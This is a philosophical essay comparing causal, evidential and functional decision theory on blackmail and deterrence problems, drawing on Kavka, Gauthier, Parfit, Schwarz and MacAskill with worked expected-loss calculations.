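Suppose that threateners decide whom to approach by studying brain scans. If they will scan Bob tomorrow, he can lower the chance of a threat from 0.8 to 0.05 by turning himself into a refuser today. The change is worth $300 to him, like any other binding device. Now suppose they scanned him last year and will rely on that scan. He thinks it shows someone who pays, and nothing he does today will alter it, so the chance of a threat is 0.8 whether or not he changes. Becoming a refuser would raise his expected loss from $800 to $8,000, so under CDT he would pay up to $7,200 to avoid the change.

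If Alice uses only last year's scan, Bob's change can't influence her forecast, even if she doesn't make the forecast until tomorrow.

Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the agent that a causal decision theorist would design if it expected to face Newcomb's problem. This successor takes one box if the predictor examined the successor itself, but takes both if the predictor examined the original agent and worked out what successor it would write. Any further agents the successor creates will use the same cutoff, which is the moment when the original agent wrote the first successor's code.

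Soares and Fallenstein use this limitation against CDT in a problem they call Retro Blackmail. It resembles their case of the virus that will crash the market, but the researcher has a copy of the trading program's *original* code. After he obtains it but before he decides whether to release the virus, the program has a chance to modify itself so that it would refuse to pay. The researcher knows this and accounts for it in his prediction.

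A program that follows CDT declines the modification. It treats the researcher's prediction as independent of what it does now, because the prediction concerns a copy of its earlier code. If the virus is coming anyway, a program that can still pay loses $100 million instead of $150 million. A program that was certain the virus was coming might pay as much as $49 million to avoid the modification. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus.

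Soares and Fallenstein think the program should reason differently. The copy that the researcher studies will face the same choice about whether to modify itself and decide the same way. If the program accepts the modification, so does the copy, and the researcher leaves both alone. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that we can't expect a system that starts with CDT to repair the theory's faults by improving itself.

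A causal theorist can reply that the program is right to decline, because its choice has no effect on the prediction. But it is awkward for a theory of rational choice to recommend its own replacement just before some predictions and advise against it just after others. Yudkowsky and Soares claim an advantage for FDT here because, as far as they know, an agent who follows it never wants to switch to another theory in a "fair" problem, roughly one in which her results depend on her behavior and not on the theory that produces it.

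### Pride and resentment

Bob could also refuse because he hates giving in. CDT doesn't restrict what an agent can want, so a plumber who values dignity enough could turn down $6 an hour without violating CDT.

Schwarz proposes pride as an alternative to FDT. In his example, Stormy considers blackmailing Donald over an indiscretion. If he exposes her instead of paying, they both suffer. If Donald cares only about his own comfort, CDT recommends paying. But if he is so proud that he would rather bring them both down than pay, CDT recommends exposing her, and if Stormy knows this, she has no reason to blackmail him. Schwarz says that CDT agents with a "vengeful streak", like FDT agents, would rarely face blackmail.

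Suppose Bob's pride makes avoiding submission worth v dollars to him, and he is sure that paying would protect him. He refuses Alice's demand for $1,000 if v is more than 10,000q − 1,000, where q is again the chance that she presses the button after a refusal. If v is $4,000, he refuses unless q is above 0.5. If he is certain that she will press, v has to be above $9,000 for him to refuse.

This kind of pride gives less protection against small demands. If refusing means certain ruin, a Bob who would give up $9,500 to avoid submitting refuses to pay $1,000 but pays $400, because refusing the smaller demand would cost him $9,600 more than paying it. If Alice knows how proud he is, she asks for a little less than $500. He is safe from every demand only if avoiding submission is worth at least $10,000 to him, which is everything he has.

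The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that such feelings can make people richer even though they lead to costly acts. In one of his examples, a man owns a $200 briefcase and would lose $300 in pay by taking a thief to court. If he cared only about money, he would not go to court, and a thief who knew this could steal from him safely. If he would be furious enough to go to court anyway, he is more likely to keep his briefcase.

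Pride helps in this way only if other people notice it. Suppose threateners can't tell proud people from payers. Each threatener gains $1,000 from a payer and loses $500 on a proud target, so threats are profitable whenever fewer than two thirds of the population are proud. If the proportion is higher, most threateners give up, but a few still make threats by mistake. Such a threat costs a proud person $10,000 and a payer only $1,000. If people who do better have more children or imitators, payers multiply until threats become profitable again. Frank answered that emotions tend to show in the face and voice in ways that are hard to fake.

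A tendency to refuse at a loss can also survive without anyone recognising it in advance. Schwarz recommends Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract*, which includes evolutionary models of the ultimatum game. In some of these models, responders who reject greedy offers persist in the population. This tendency lowers their payoff only when they receive a greedy offer, so there is little selection pressure against it once greedy proposers are rare.

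These accounts help explain why people often refuse to give in when paying would be cheaper. They don't answer the original complaint about CDT, which concerned a Bob who cares only about his money. Making him proud protects him by giving him a different aim. If Alice threatens him anyway, he ends up with nothing, and the Bob who only wanted to keep his $10,000 would care little about the satisfaction of having refused.

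Schwarz concedes that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes, in a world like ours, if they followed FDT. But he thinks it would be insane for someone who cares only about avoiding ruin, and who will never be in a similar situation again, to accept ruin rather than pay a blackmailer $1. If he were designing a successful agent, he would build one that followed CDT but cared about what happened to others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and so miss the million, but he doesn't consider this much of a handicap because such situations practically never arise. Blackmail is much more common, and a selfish causal decision theorist who has built no reputation and made no binding commitment will still pay when he believes the threat.

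## Whether a useful disposition makes refusal rational

Suppose Bob has trained himself to refuse threats, and threateners can tell. On the earlier figures, the training cut his chance of being threatened from 0.8 to 0.05 and his expected loss from $800 to $500, so CDT recommended it. But Alice sets her timer and threatens him anyway. Nobody else will hear of it, and he will never face another threat. He keeps $9,000 if he pays and loses everything if he refuses. His training strongly inclines him to refuse, but he hasn't locked his money away, so he can still pay.

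CDT now recommends paying. Some philosophers reply that if it was rational for Bob to become a refuser, it must be rational for him to refuse.

Their arguments are about threateners rather than targets because the debate grew out of nuclear deterrence. A government may threaten to retaliate against a nuclear attack in the hope of never having to. If the enemy attacks anyway, retaliating may kill millions of people and protect nobody. Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* describes a critique of deterrence that says the people who implement such a policy must be immoral, irrational or both. Bob is in a similar position. He adopted a policy because of its effect on other people, it didn't have that effect on Alice, and now it requires him to ruin himself.

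### Judging the intention and the act separately

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because its rival would probably discover a bluff through spies or leaks. The intention would very probably work, and the harm it threatens is no greater than the harm it prevents. But if it failed, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka's argument about this case has four steps:

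1. When a disaster involving grave injustice is at stake, an agent should do whatever has the highest expected utility, provided there is little risk that he will end up doing something inherently evil.
2. Forming the intention to retaliate has the highest expected utility, because it will probably prevent the attack, and then nobody will have to retaliate.
3. So it is right to form the intention.
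4. But it would be wrong to carry it out.

This conflicts with the principle that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. Kavka thinks the principle seems obvious because intentions usually matter only through the acts they lead to. A deterrent intention also affects other people directly, and if it succeeds, there is never an occasion to act on it. Someone can therefore want to have the intention without wanting to carry it out.

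Kavka also argues that a rational and good person can't form this intention just by deciding to. To intend something rationally, he must see adequate reasons for doing it, and he sees conclusive reasons against retaliating. He would have to change himself indirectly, perhaps through a re-education programme that left him caring more about retribution than about innocent lives. Kavka accepts that it could be right for a good person to corrupt himself in this way. Strategists had suggested handing control of a threat to a vengeful person or a machine, and Kavka adds that an agent's own future self can serve the same purpose. Bob's training is a milder example, because he has arranged for his later self to do something his earlier self would have thought foolish.

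David Lewis sides with Kavka in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), which considers both morality and instrumental rationality, meaning how well one serves one's ends, whatever they are. Anthony Kenny avoids the paradox by concluding that forming the intention to retaliate is wrong after all, and David Gauthier by concluding that carrying it out is right. Lewis rejects both conclusions. Gauthier argues that nobody can consistently accept a deterrent policy and reject the acts it requires. Lewis replies that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so we can approve of the first and condemn the second without contradiction. In the same way, Bob's training was a good idea even if it now causes him to do something irrational.

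Lewis also considered a point in Gauthier's favour. An intention seems to consist partly of a desire, so someone who makes himself intend to retaliate must give himself a desire that retaliating would satisfy, which might make retaliating rational. Lewis answered that it would be rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire conflicts with the rest of what the agent wants. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, gives more weight to the change, and holds that an agent's preferences can rationally change when he forms the intention. CDT would recommend refusing if Bob's training had made him prefer ruin to submission, like the proud Bob, but the Bob we are considering still cares only about his money.

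Lewis thought the paradox had nothing to do with actual nuclear deterrence. After an attack, a president couldn't know that retaliation was useless, since it might destroy weapons the enemy hadn't yet fired or help to stop the war. An intention to retaliate only when it might do some good would be frightening enough to deter anyone. Most real refusals involve similar uncertainty. A target can seldom be sure that the threatener isn't bluffing or that nobody will learn he paid, so CDT may recommend refusing. Bob's case is unusual because it excludes these possibilities.

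### Gauthier and the threat-ignorer

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) reconstructs Gauthier's argument, which began with promises. Gauthier argued that people who would break a promise whenever it benefited them often can't hide this, so others exclude them from useful agreements. They would do better to be trustworthy, even though they would then sometimes keep promises when doing so was worse for them. According to Gauthier, a disposition is rational if having it can be expected to be best for the agent, and an act is rational if it comes from such a disposition.

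In Bob's case, the argument is that he accepted a 5% chance of ruin when he became a refuser, and that he faced so few threats only because he was willing to be ruined. Gauthier similarly said that a threatener whose threat has failed has a reason to carry it out, because her policy's expected value depended on her willingness to do so. Parfit replies, "So what?" Her prospects may have depended on that willingness in the past, but this doesn't explain why she should stick to the policy now.

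Parfit's main counterexample concerns the target of a threat. Two people on a desert island can read each other's intentions. One of them regularly threatens to set off a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The other can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and he does. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to keep the coconut and die.

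He later revised his principle so that acting on a disposition is rational only if the agent still has reason to believe that acquiring it made his life go better. The islander has just learned that his disposition is about to kill him, so he may hand over the coconut. Parfit then changed the story so that the islander would have died some time ago if he hadn't become a threat-ignorer. Acquiring the disposition has now made his life go better even if he dies today, so under the revised principle he should keep the coconut. He should do so even if a rescue party has just landed and he would soon be free if he gave it up.

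We can construct a similar case with money. Suppose Bob receives $10,000 a year, is a refuser for 13 years, and is threatened only in the last. Refusing then costs him $10,000. A payer would have lost an average of $800 a year, or $10,400 over the 13 years, so Bob has done better as a refuser even if he now refuses, and the revised principle makes refusing rational. If Alice had threatened him in the first year instead, the principle would have permitted him to pay. Yet his options are the same in both years, since he keeps $9,000 if he pays and nothing if he refuses.

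Parfit suggested that Gauthier could avoid this result by asking whether *having* the disposition benefits the agent at the time of the act. But Gauthier would then have to give up his conclusion about promises. The table includes a trustworthy traveller in Parfit's Hitchhiker who has reached town and could leave without paying and face no consequences.

| Acting on a disposition is rational if the agent has reason to believe that | Bob, threatened in year 1 | Bob, threatened in year 13 | Traveller in town |
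|---|---|---|---|
| acquiring it would improve his life, judged when he acquired it | Refuses | Refuses | Pays the driver |
| acquiring it did improve his life, judged now | Pays Alice | Refuses | Pays the driver |
| having it is improving his life now | Pays Alice | Pays Alice | Keeps the money |

Gauthier wanted the traveller to pay. The principles that require this also require Bob to accept ruin in at least one of the two years.

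Parfit thinks Gauthier can't defend Bob's refusal by saying that Bob's training leaves him unable to pay. If only the islander's own desires and dispositions prevent him from handing over the coconut, he could have acted otherwise in the sense that matters. The strength of his disposition may excuse him, but it doesn't make his act rational.

### The robber and the drug

In another of Parfit's cases, which he calls "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", a robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. Even if the man opens it, the robber may kill the whole family to avoid being caught. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Threats no longer influence him and he can't call the police, so the robber has little reason to stay or to kill anyone. While the drug lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts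 because he wants to preserve them.

Taking the drug was rational, but Parfit considers it absurd to call burning the manuscripts rational too. Gauthier answered that the crazy behaviour is what convinces the robber, so it benefits the man and is rational on anyone's view. Parfit therefore added to the example that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does. In this version, burning the manuscripts achieves nothing, but it still results from a useful disposition, so it counts as rational under Gauthier's principle.

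This seems to me a strong objection to the general principle, but it is less clear that it supports paying Alice. Burning manuscripts is an accidental side effect of the drug, whereas Bob's tendency to refuse is what discourages threateners. Someone could hold that a disposition makes an act rational only when it is useful *because* it is a disposition to perform that act.

Parfit's reply to Gauthier on deterrence also bears on this suggestion. A policy may require the agent to have an intention or disposition without requiring the act. Bob's years without threats depended on what threateners believed he would do, and refusing Alice now adds nothing to those years. If he lost his disposition after she set the timer, he would keep every benefit it had brought him and save $9,000.

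### Which dispositions to compare

Gauthier's principle also depends on which dispositions are available for comparison. Bob has at least three to consider.

| Disposition | Chance of a threat | Loss if threatened | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays, and threateners can tell | 0.8 | $1,000 | $800 |
| Refuses, and threateners can tell | 0.05 | $10,000 | $500 |
| Pays, but threateners take him for a refuser | 0.05 | $1,000 | $50 |

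Refusing is best only if we leave out the last row. Gauthier left out the equivalent row for promises because he thought people are too "translucent" to conceal their intentions reliably. But he also wrote that a rational disposition must do as well as any that is "humanly possible". Parfit points out that some people surely can appear trustworthy while remaining ready to cheat. If we include their disposition, trustworthiness is irrational even for people who could never deceive anyone. If each person should consider only the dispositions open to him, a bad liar in Bob's position should refuse Alice and a good liar should pay her.

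Temporary dispositions raise a similar problem. Bob would do best to remain a refuser until a threat arrived and then stop being one. If threateners foresaw the change, they would treat him as a payer and he would lose $800 on average, but otherwise he would lose only $50. Parfit objects that Gauthier compares permanent dispositions when he discusses promises but allows a temporary one in the robbery, where he calls a brief period of insanity rational. Someone who had to be either sane or insane for the rest of his life would do better to stay sane and give the robber the money.

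Gauthier could say that a disposition with exceptions would protect a threat-ignorer less, since threateners would look for the exceptions. Parfit accepts this and stipulates that only the unqualified disposition would have worked on the island. But this only explains why the islander couldn't have acquired a better disposition beforehand. Now that the bomb is about to go off, he would do better to lose the one he has. On Gauthier's own theory, it would be rational to have a tendency to drop dispositions when they become disastrous, as long as having that tendency did no harm earlier.

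### Assurances that pay and threats that fail

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier made the contrast between promises and threats central to his theory. His example, adapted from Hume, concerns two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Suppose help with the harvest is worth $500 to the farmer whose crops ripen first, and helping his neighbour in return would cost him $200. The neighbour will help only if she believes he will return the favour, and he is a poor liar. He is about to retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect.

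If he takes the help and returns it, he gains $300. He would gain $500 by taking the help and leaving, but he can't choose this in advance, because he can't sincerely assure her that he will help while planning not to. If he gives no assurance, he gains nothing. Gauthier concludes that he should give the assurance and honour it. The best course of action he can choose as a whole includes helping her, which gives him a reason to help when the time comes.

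Parfit would describe the farmer as rationally making himself irrational. Gauthier thinks this description treats success in action like truth in belief. A belief can be useful but false, because truth doesn't depend on how we reason. Gauthier denies that acts have any such independent standard. He holds that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go as well as possible, counting the acts it makes possible as well as the acts it recommends. An act is then rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it.

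Gauthier applied this to Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich scholar will put $1,000,000 in someone's account at midnight if she then sincerely intends to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. By morning the money is either in the account or not, so drinking gains her nothing. Gauthier thinks she should drink it anyway. He notes that she would spend the night tied to a couch, with a tube ready to deliver the toxin, if that were the only way to get the money, and making up her mind is an easier way. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, denies that drinking is rational because the intention was. He also rejects the suggestion that by forming the intention she makes herself a promise.

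Under Gauthier's revised theory, it is rational to commit oneself to an act only if performing it would leave one better off than making no commitment. The toxin drinker passes this test, and so does the farmer, who ends up $300 ahead. As MacIntosh explains in a later article, this implies that it is never rational to form an intention if acting on it would leave one's life worse than never having had it.

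Carrying out a failed threat doesn't pass the test in Gauthier's later theory. If Alice presses the button after a refusal, she has $9,500, whereas she would have $10,000 if she had never threatened anyone. A refusal that failed to deter doesn't pass either. If Bob had never become a refuser, the most he could have lost to Alice's threat was $1,000, but refusing her now costs him $10,000. So on a single occasion, the theory agrees with CDT that Bob should pay Alice. It disagrees with CDT about the traveller and supports her paying the $1,000, because being rescued and paying leaves her far better off than she would have been without her assurance.

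Under Gauthier's later standard, however, Bob can't rationally commit himself to refusing a threat just by making up his mind, because he can tell in advance that refusing would leave him worse off than if he had made no commitment. His expected loss is therefore $800 again. Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) calls the change a retreat. Under the later theory, agents keep the benefits of assurances but lose those of deterrence.

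Parfit objects more generally to inferring that a theory is true from the benefits of believing it. We might do better if we believed that keeping costly commitments was rational. But a demon might reward people for believing that only agents called Bertie who wear pink bow ties act rationally. The reward would give us a practical reason to acquire the belief, but no evidence for it. Gauthier conceded that beliefs rewarded by such a demon could be false. He therefore needs some other reason to think that the rationality of an act depends on the benefits of a way of deliberating, which his opponents deny.

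### Resolutions and hypothetical plans

Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice replaces the disposition with an actual resolution. As Greene describes it, a resolute chooser works out the best plan, resolves to follow it, and acts on that resolution even if another act would then be better for her. Bob refuses Alice if he resolved last month to refuse all threats, but he pays if he had never thought about blackmail until her message arrived, because he has no resolution to act on. Greene considers this a weakness, because agents who get no warning lose the advantage. Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory is closer to Gauthier's original idea and is meant to be a more defensible version of it.

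Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory asks what the agent *would* have committed herself to. She chooses the strategy for all possible decision problems that looks best from her initial beliefs, before she has any evidence about her situation. This would cover someone who had never thought about blackmail, but the answer depends on a probability that is hard to estimate. In the case of the brain scans, let x be Bob's initial probability that the scan is still to come when his strategy takes effect. As before, refusing has an expected loss of $500 if it is and $8,000 if an earlier scan already shows a payer, while paying loses him $800 either way. Refusing is the better strategy if

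500x + 8,000(1 − x) < 800

which requires x to be above 0.96. Greene doubts that an agent stripped of all her evidence would have any definite probability for where she is in time.

In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett proposes a recent relative of these views, a policy-based causal decision theory meant for artificial agents. It keeps CDT's causal notion of dependence but evaluates policies, and in some cases it ignores what the agent has observed. Barnett admits that this is counterintuitive but defends it as a virtue in an agent that needs to give reliable assurances. If the theory treated Alice's threat as one of the observations to ignore, Bob would refuse, because he would still be choosing between losing $500 and losing $800 on average.

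### Judging theories by their success

Greene proposes to settle such disagreements with imagined experiments. A researcher testing a drug varies the treatment, holds everything else fixed and compares the results. In decision theory, we can vary either the agent's act or the theory the agent follows.

Suppose we compare theories by following 100 agents who refuse threats and 100 who pay. Five of the refusers receive threats and lose $50,000 in total, while 80 of the payers receive threats and lose $80,000 in total. The theory that recommends refusing does better. Now suppose we compare acts by considering only the five refusers who have already received a threat. They lose $50,000 if they all refuse and $5,000 if they all pay.

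Greene says a fair experiment must give agents accurate beliefs and unlimited ability to think, and must not reward or punish a theory as such. If a demon kills everyone who follows CDT, that is no more evidence against CDT than poisoning patients would be against a flu treatment. Bob's case doesn't reward or punish a theory as such, because threateners care whether he will refuse, not which theory leads him to refuse. An experiment on theories must also begin when the agent can first adopt one. If threateners had chosen their targets before then, the experiment would not count the benefit of deterring them by following a theory that recommends refusal.

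Greene argues that the experiment on theories decides what Bob should do now because rationality shouldn't be a handicap. If agents have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, those who tend to do best are presumably the most rational. Gauthier had made a similar complaint about the orthodox view, and Parfit replied that any good theory must allow for situations that reward irrationality. Even Gauthier accepted that someone might reward bad reasoning about matters of fact, but that this wouldn't make the reasoning good.

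The comparison of 100 refusers with 100 payers shows that Bob was right to train himself to refuse, as CDT already implied. It shows that he should refuse Alice only if we also assume that he should now act as the more successful group does. Schwarz points out that someone who is already facing a blackmailer does much better under CDT, so which group does better depends on where the comparison starts. But he concedes that neither he nor his opponents can prove from neutral premises what that person should do.

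## Blackmailers who predict whether the target will pay

Under both CDT and Gauthier's later theory, Bob should pay Alice if she has already threatened him and nothing else is at stake. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends refusing even then if Alice picked Bob because she predicted that he would pay. Bob doesn't need to have trained himself or resolved to refuse.

### Choosing an output

Yudkowsky and Soares treat an agent's way of deciding as a mathematical function that takes her beliefs and observations and returns an act. Someone else can compute the same function, just as two calculators can both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 without affecting each other. A predictor who reproduces the agent's reasoning will therefore reach the same answer as she does, unless he makes a mistake.

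Yudkowsky and Soares call this connection subjunctive dependence. It includes ordinary causal dependence but excludes coincidence. For example, if calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if the one in Paris had been green. Levinstein and Soares later defended the same theory in a philosophy journal, in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020).

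FDT's formula differs from CDT's only in what the agent supposes:

CDT: EU(A) = Σ P(O would follow if the agent did A) × u(O)

FDT: EU(A) = Σ P(O would follow if the agent's decision procedure produced A) × u(O)

Yudkowsky and Soares make this more precise with Judea Pearl's method for causal reasoning, which uses a graph showing which variables depend on which. The operation do(X = x) sets X to x, recalculates everything that depends on X, and leaves the rest unchanged. Let V be the agent's utility, E(V) its expected value, and s what she has observed.

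CDT: choose the A with the highest E(V | do(act = A), observation = s)

FDT: choose the A with the highest E(V | do(output of the procedure given s = A))

In CDT the agent imagines changing her physical act, while in FDT she imagines changing the output of her procedure, which also changes any accurate prediction of that output. CDT also holds the observation s fixed. In FDT, s only determines which output she is choosing, namely her response to s, so she may conclude that if she responded differently, she would probably never have observed s. This matters a great deal in blackmail because the target sees the threat before answering it.

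If nobody predicts or copies the agent's reasoning, FDT and CDT agree. For example, if Alice threatens everyone she meets, Bob gives her the same answer under both theories.

### Mechanical Blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with Mechanical Blackmail, a case from Soares and Fallenstein's earlier paper. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it on the internet, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. It will stop only if the target pays $1,000 within 24 hours.

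She wants the $1,000 but doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she first predicts whether the target would pay if he received a blackmail letter. If she predicts that he would, she starts the program, which automatically sends him the letter. If she predicts that he wouldn't, she does nothing. Her predictions are always right. The target has just received the letter.

Under CDT, he pays because the program is already running and $1,000 will stop it. In Bob's rule, p is 0, q is 1 and the critical risk is only 0.001. He has no reason to doubt the threat because, as with Alice's timer, the blackmailer has no further decision to make.

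He also pays under EDT. He already knows that the letter has come, so his choice gives him no evidence about that, and he loses $1,000 conditional on paying and $1,000,000 conditional on refusing. In XOR Blackmail, an evidential theorist pays because paying is evidence that there are no termites, but here the payment prevents the harm.

A follower of either theory would have paid up to $1,000 beforehand to bind himself to refuse.

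Under FDT, the target compares two possible outputs of his decision procedure. If its response to the letter is to pay, the blackmailer predicts this and starts the program, and he loses $1,000. If its response is to refuse, she predicts this and doesn't start the program, so he loses nothing. He therefore refuses. He also doesn't want to switch to CDT just long enough to pay, because the blackmailer would have predicted that too.

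But a target who follows FDT could never receive this letter, because the blackmailer's predictions are never wrong. A commenter on Schwarz's post concluded that the cases in which FDT agents fare badly when blackmailed are logically impossible. Schwarz answered that he had meant blackmailers who are very reliable but occasionally wrong.

### How accurate the blackmailer must be

Suppose the blackmailer correctly predicts payers and refusers with the same probability, a. A payer receives the letter with probability a and loses $1,000 when he does, so he loses 1,000a on average. A refuser receives it only if she makes a mistake, but then he loses $1,000,000, for an average loss of 1,000,000(1 − a). Refusing is better when

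1,000,000(1 − a) < 1,000a

which requires a to be above 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999.

| Accuracy | Payer's average loss | Refuser's average loss | Under FDT the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $900 | $100,000 | Pays |
| 99% | $990 | $10,000 | Pays |
| 99.9% | $999 | $1,000 | Pays |
| 99.99% | $999.90 | $100 | Refuses |

Most people would call a blackmailer who is right 99% of the time an excellent judge of character, but an FDT agent pays her.

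Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar calculation in which payers always receive the letter. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer with a probability of 0.0009, refusers lose $900 on average and payers lose $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses. If the probability is 0.0011, refusers lose $1,100 and he pays. (The paper prints the higher error rate as 0.011%, but at that rate refusers would lose only $110.)

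In general, if the blackmailer demands d and threatens a loss of L, refusing is better when a is above L/(L + d). In Alice's case, with $10,000 at stake and a timer that carries out the threat, the threshold is about 91% for a demand of $1,000 and 53% for a demand of $9,000. FDT therefore protects best against large demands. Refusing a very small demand is worthwhile only if the predictor is almost always right.

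These thresholds hold only if the two kinds of mistake are equally common. Otherwise, the target should compare how often payers and refusers receive letters. With $1,000 demanded and $1,000,000 at stake, refusing is better only if payers are more than 1,000 times as likely to receive one. Suppose the blackmailer writes to only a tenth of the payers she identifies. Refusing is then better only if refusers have less than a one in 10,000 chance of hearing from her.

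Careless blackmailers also weaken the case for refusing. Suppose that 998 blackmailers out of 1,000 predict perfectly and the other two write to everybody. If the target can't tell which kind has written to him, a refuser has a 0.2% chance of receiving a letter and loses $2,000 on average, so under FDT he should pay. To justify refusing, he must also believe that the prediction depended on his own decision procedure. The calculation also treats the blackmailer's behaviour as fixed, but threateners may adapt to their targets' policies.

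### Refusing with the letter in hand

Schwarz's main objection to FDT is a case in which a target can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never be in a similar situation again. The blackmailer is extremely reliable, but not infallible, at predicting how people will react. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that this is irrelevant: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

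Another commenter, James, objected that FDT recommends paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. The formula partly supports him. If ruin is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer makes fewer than about one mistake in a million, and no known blackmailer is that reliable. But Schwarz answered that an FDT agent would still choose ruin over paying $1 if the blackmailer were reliable enough, which is all his objection requires.

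He also points out that the comparison is strange. When evaluating refusal, the target mostly imagines situations in which no letter has arrived and he has nothing to refuse, and almost all the advantages of refusing come from those situations.

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, turns this complaint into a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who knows her situation and exactly what each act would get her should choose the act that gets her the most. MacAskill's example has two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if she takes it, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent, predicted that the agent would take the right box, and therefore put the bomb in the left one. If she had predicted the left box, she would have left it empty. Her predictions were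 wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. The agent is the last person in the universe, so her choice won't influence anyone else.

Under FDT she takes the left box and burns, because a procedure of taking the left box saves $100 and almost never leads to a bomb. Nobody is threatening her, but the target of Mechanical Blackmail is in much the same position. He knows that paying will cost him $1,000 and refusing will cost him $1,000,000. Refusing therefore violates Guaranteed Payoffs too.

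Defenders of FDT reject the principle. Abram Demski told MacAskill that FDT is meant to do well as judged by the agent's prior, the probabilities she had before she observed anything about the situation. A reply under MacAskill's post adds that a decision problem should always include a procedure for putting agents into it. On this view, we should judge a theory by how its followers fare under the whole procedure. In Mechanical Blackmail, this means counting the refusers who never received a letter.

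MacAskill objected that this standard would have people ignore what they learn. Suppose someone thinks she prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tastes both and prefers hummus. By her prior, the avocado sandwich is still the better choice. The reply is that we should use the prior to evaluate whole policies, and a policy of choosing whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer does better than always choosing avocado. In most problems, the best policy is to use new information in the ordinary way. Blackmail is an exception because being known to pay makes a blackmail letter more likely to arrive.

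This answers the sandwich objection, but Schwarz's target can still ask why he should use probabilities he has since revised. He once thought that he would almost certainly never receive a letter if he was a refuser, but he has now received one.

### Real targets and predicted ones

A more ambitious defence of refusing denies that the target knows he has really received a letter. It comes from a well-known response by someone writing as dxu, which a reader mentioned to Schwarz. To predict what the target will do, the blackmailer has to imagine him responding to a letter. From the target's point of view, the imagined situation would look just like the real one. So a target can't tell, dxu argues, whether he is real or only a hypothetical version whose answer determines what happens to the real one. If he refuses, he is probably hypothetical, and his refusal has kept the real target safe.

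Schwarz replied that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he can do would make him merely hypothetical. He thought he understood what dxu meant, but found no argument that it was relevant to rational choice.

The argument is stronger if the blackmailer predicts people by running simulations so detailed that the simulated targets have experiences. A target reading the letter might then be in a simulation, where his answer causally determines whether the blackmailer starts the program. But CDT can then recommend refusing too, provided he cares about the real target's money.

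CDT's recommendation would then depend on what he expects to do. If he is confident that he will refuse, he can infer that hardly any real letters go out to people like him, so he is almost certainly in a simulation, where refusing protects the real target. If he is confident that he will pay, the real target also gets a letter, and he may think he has a 50% chance of being real. Refusing would then cost him about $500,000 in expectation and paying would cost $1,000, so he pays.

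Most predictions don't create a simulated copy of the target who might be the one reading the letter. A blackmailer might, for example, guess that a man will pay because he looks nervous. FDT may still recommend refusing to pay her, so it needs a justification that doesn't depend on the target being unsure whether he is a simulation.

### Supposing that the procedure had a different output

Under FDT, a target who refuses has to work out what would have happened if his decision procedure had recommended paying. But the procedure is a mathematical function, so it cannot give a different output for the same input, just as 6288 + 1048 cannot equal 7337. He therefore has to suppose something mathematically impossible.

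Schwarz doubts that anyone knows how to do this. When mathematicians suppose something false, they usually want to derive a contradiction. To prove that there is no largest prime number, for example, they suppose that there is one and show that there must then be a larger one. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction. A target who reasons like this can conclude both that the blackmailer would have sent a letter if his procedure had recommended paying and that she wouldn't have.

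Schwarz suggests that the target could instead suppose that he is the kind of person who pays in this situation, which is an ordinary possibility, since some people do pay. Schwarz doesn't see why Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the impossible supposition.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning, and call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They treat it as a technical problem. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproven conjecture were false, even though it may be necessarily true. Similarly, a target only needs to judge how the blackmailer's prediction would differ if the target's own procedure gave a different answer, which doesn't require a general theory of impossible suppositions. People are often quite good at this sort of judgement.

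They also argue that CDT has a similar problem, because in a deterministic world a causal theorist who in fact pays has to imagine his body refusing while his decision procedure still recommends paying. Schwarz denies that CDT requires this, since a causal theorist who imagines refusing can also imagine that his procedure recommended it.

What FDT requires is fairly clear when the predictor simulates the target perfectly, because the simulation and the target run the same procedure. It is harder to determine for other methods of prediction. MacAskill points out that someone might predict choices in Newcomb's problem from nationality, if Scots tended to take one box and the English tended to take two. Such a predictor isn't running anything like the agent's decision procedure, so FDT would presumably treat the connection as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes, although its supporters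 wanted a theory that recommends taking one.

A blackmailer might similarly write only to English people because she has found that they usually pay. An English target who follows FDT would then pay, since his decision procedure did not influence her choice. This seems less awkward than MacAskill's example. If she would have written to him regardless of his disposition, a policy of refusing would not have protected him.

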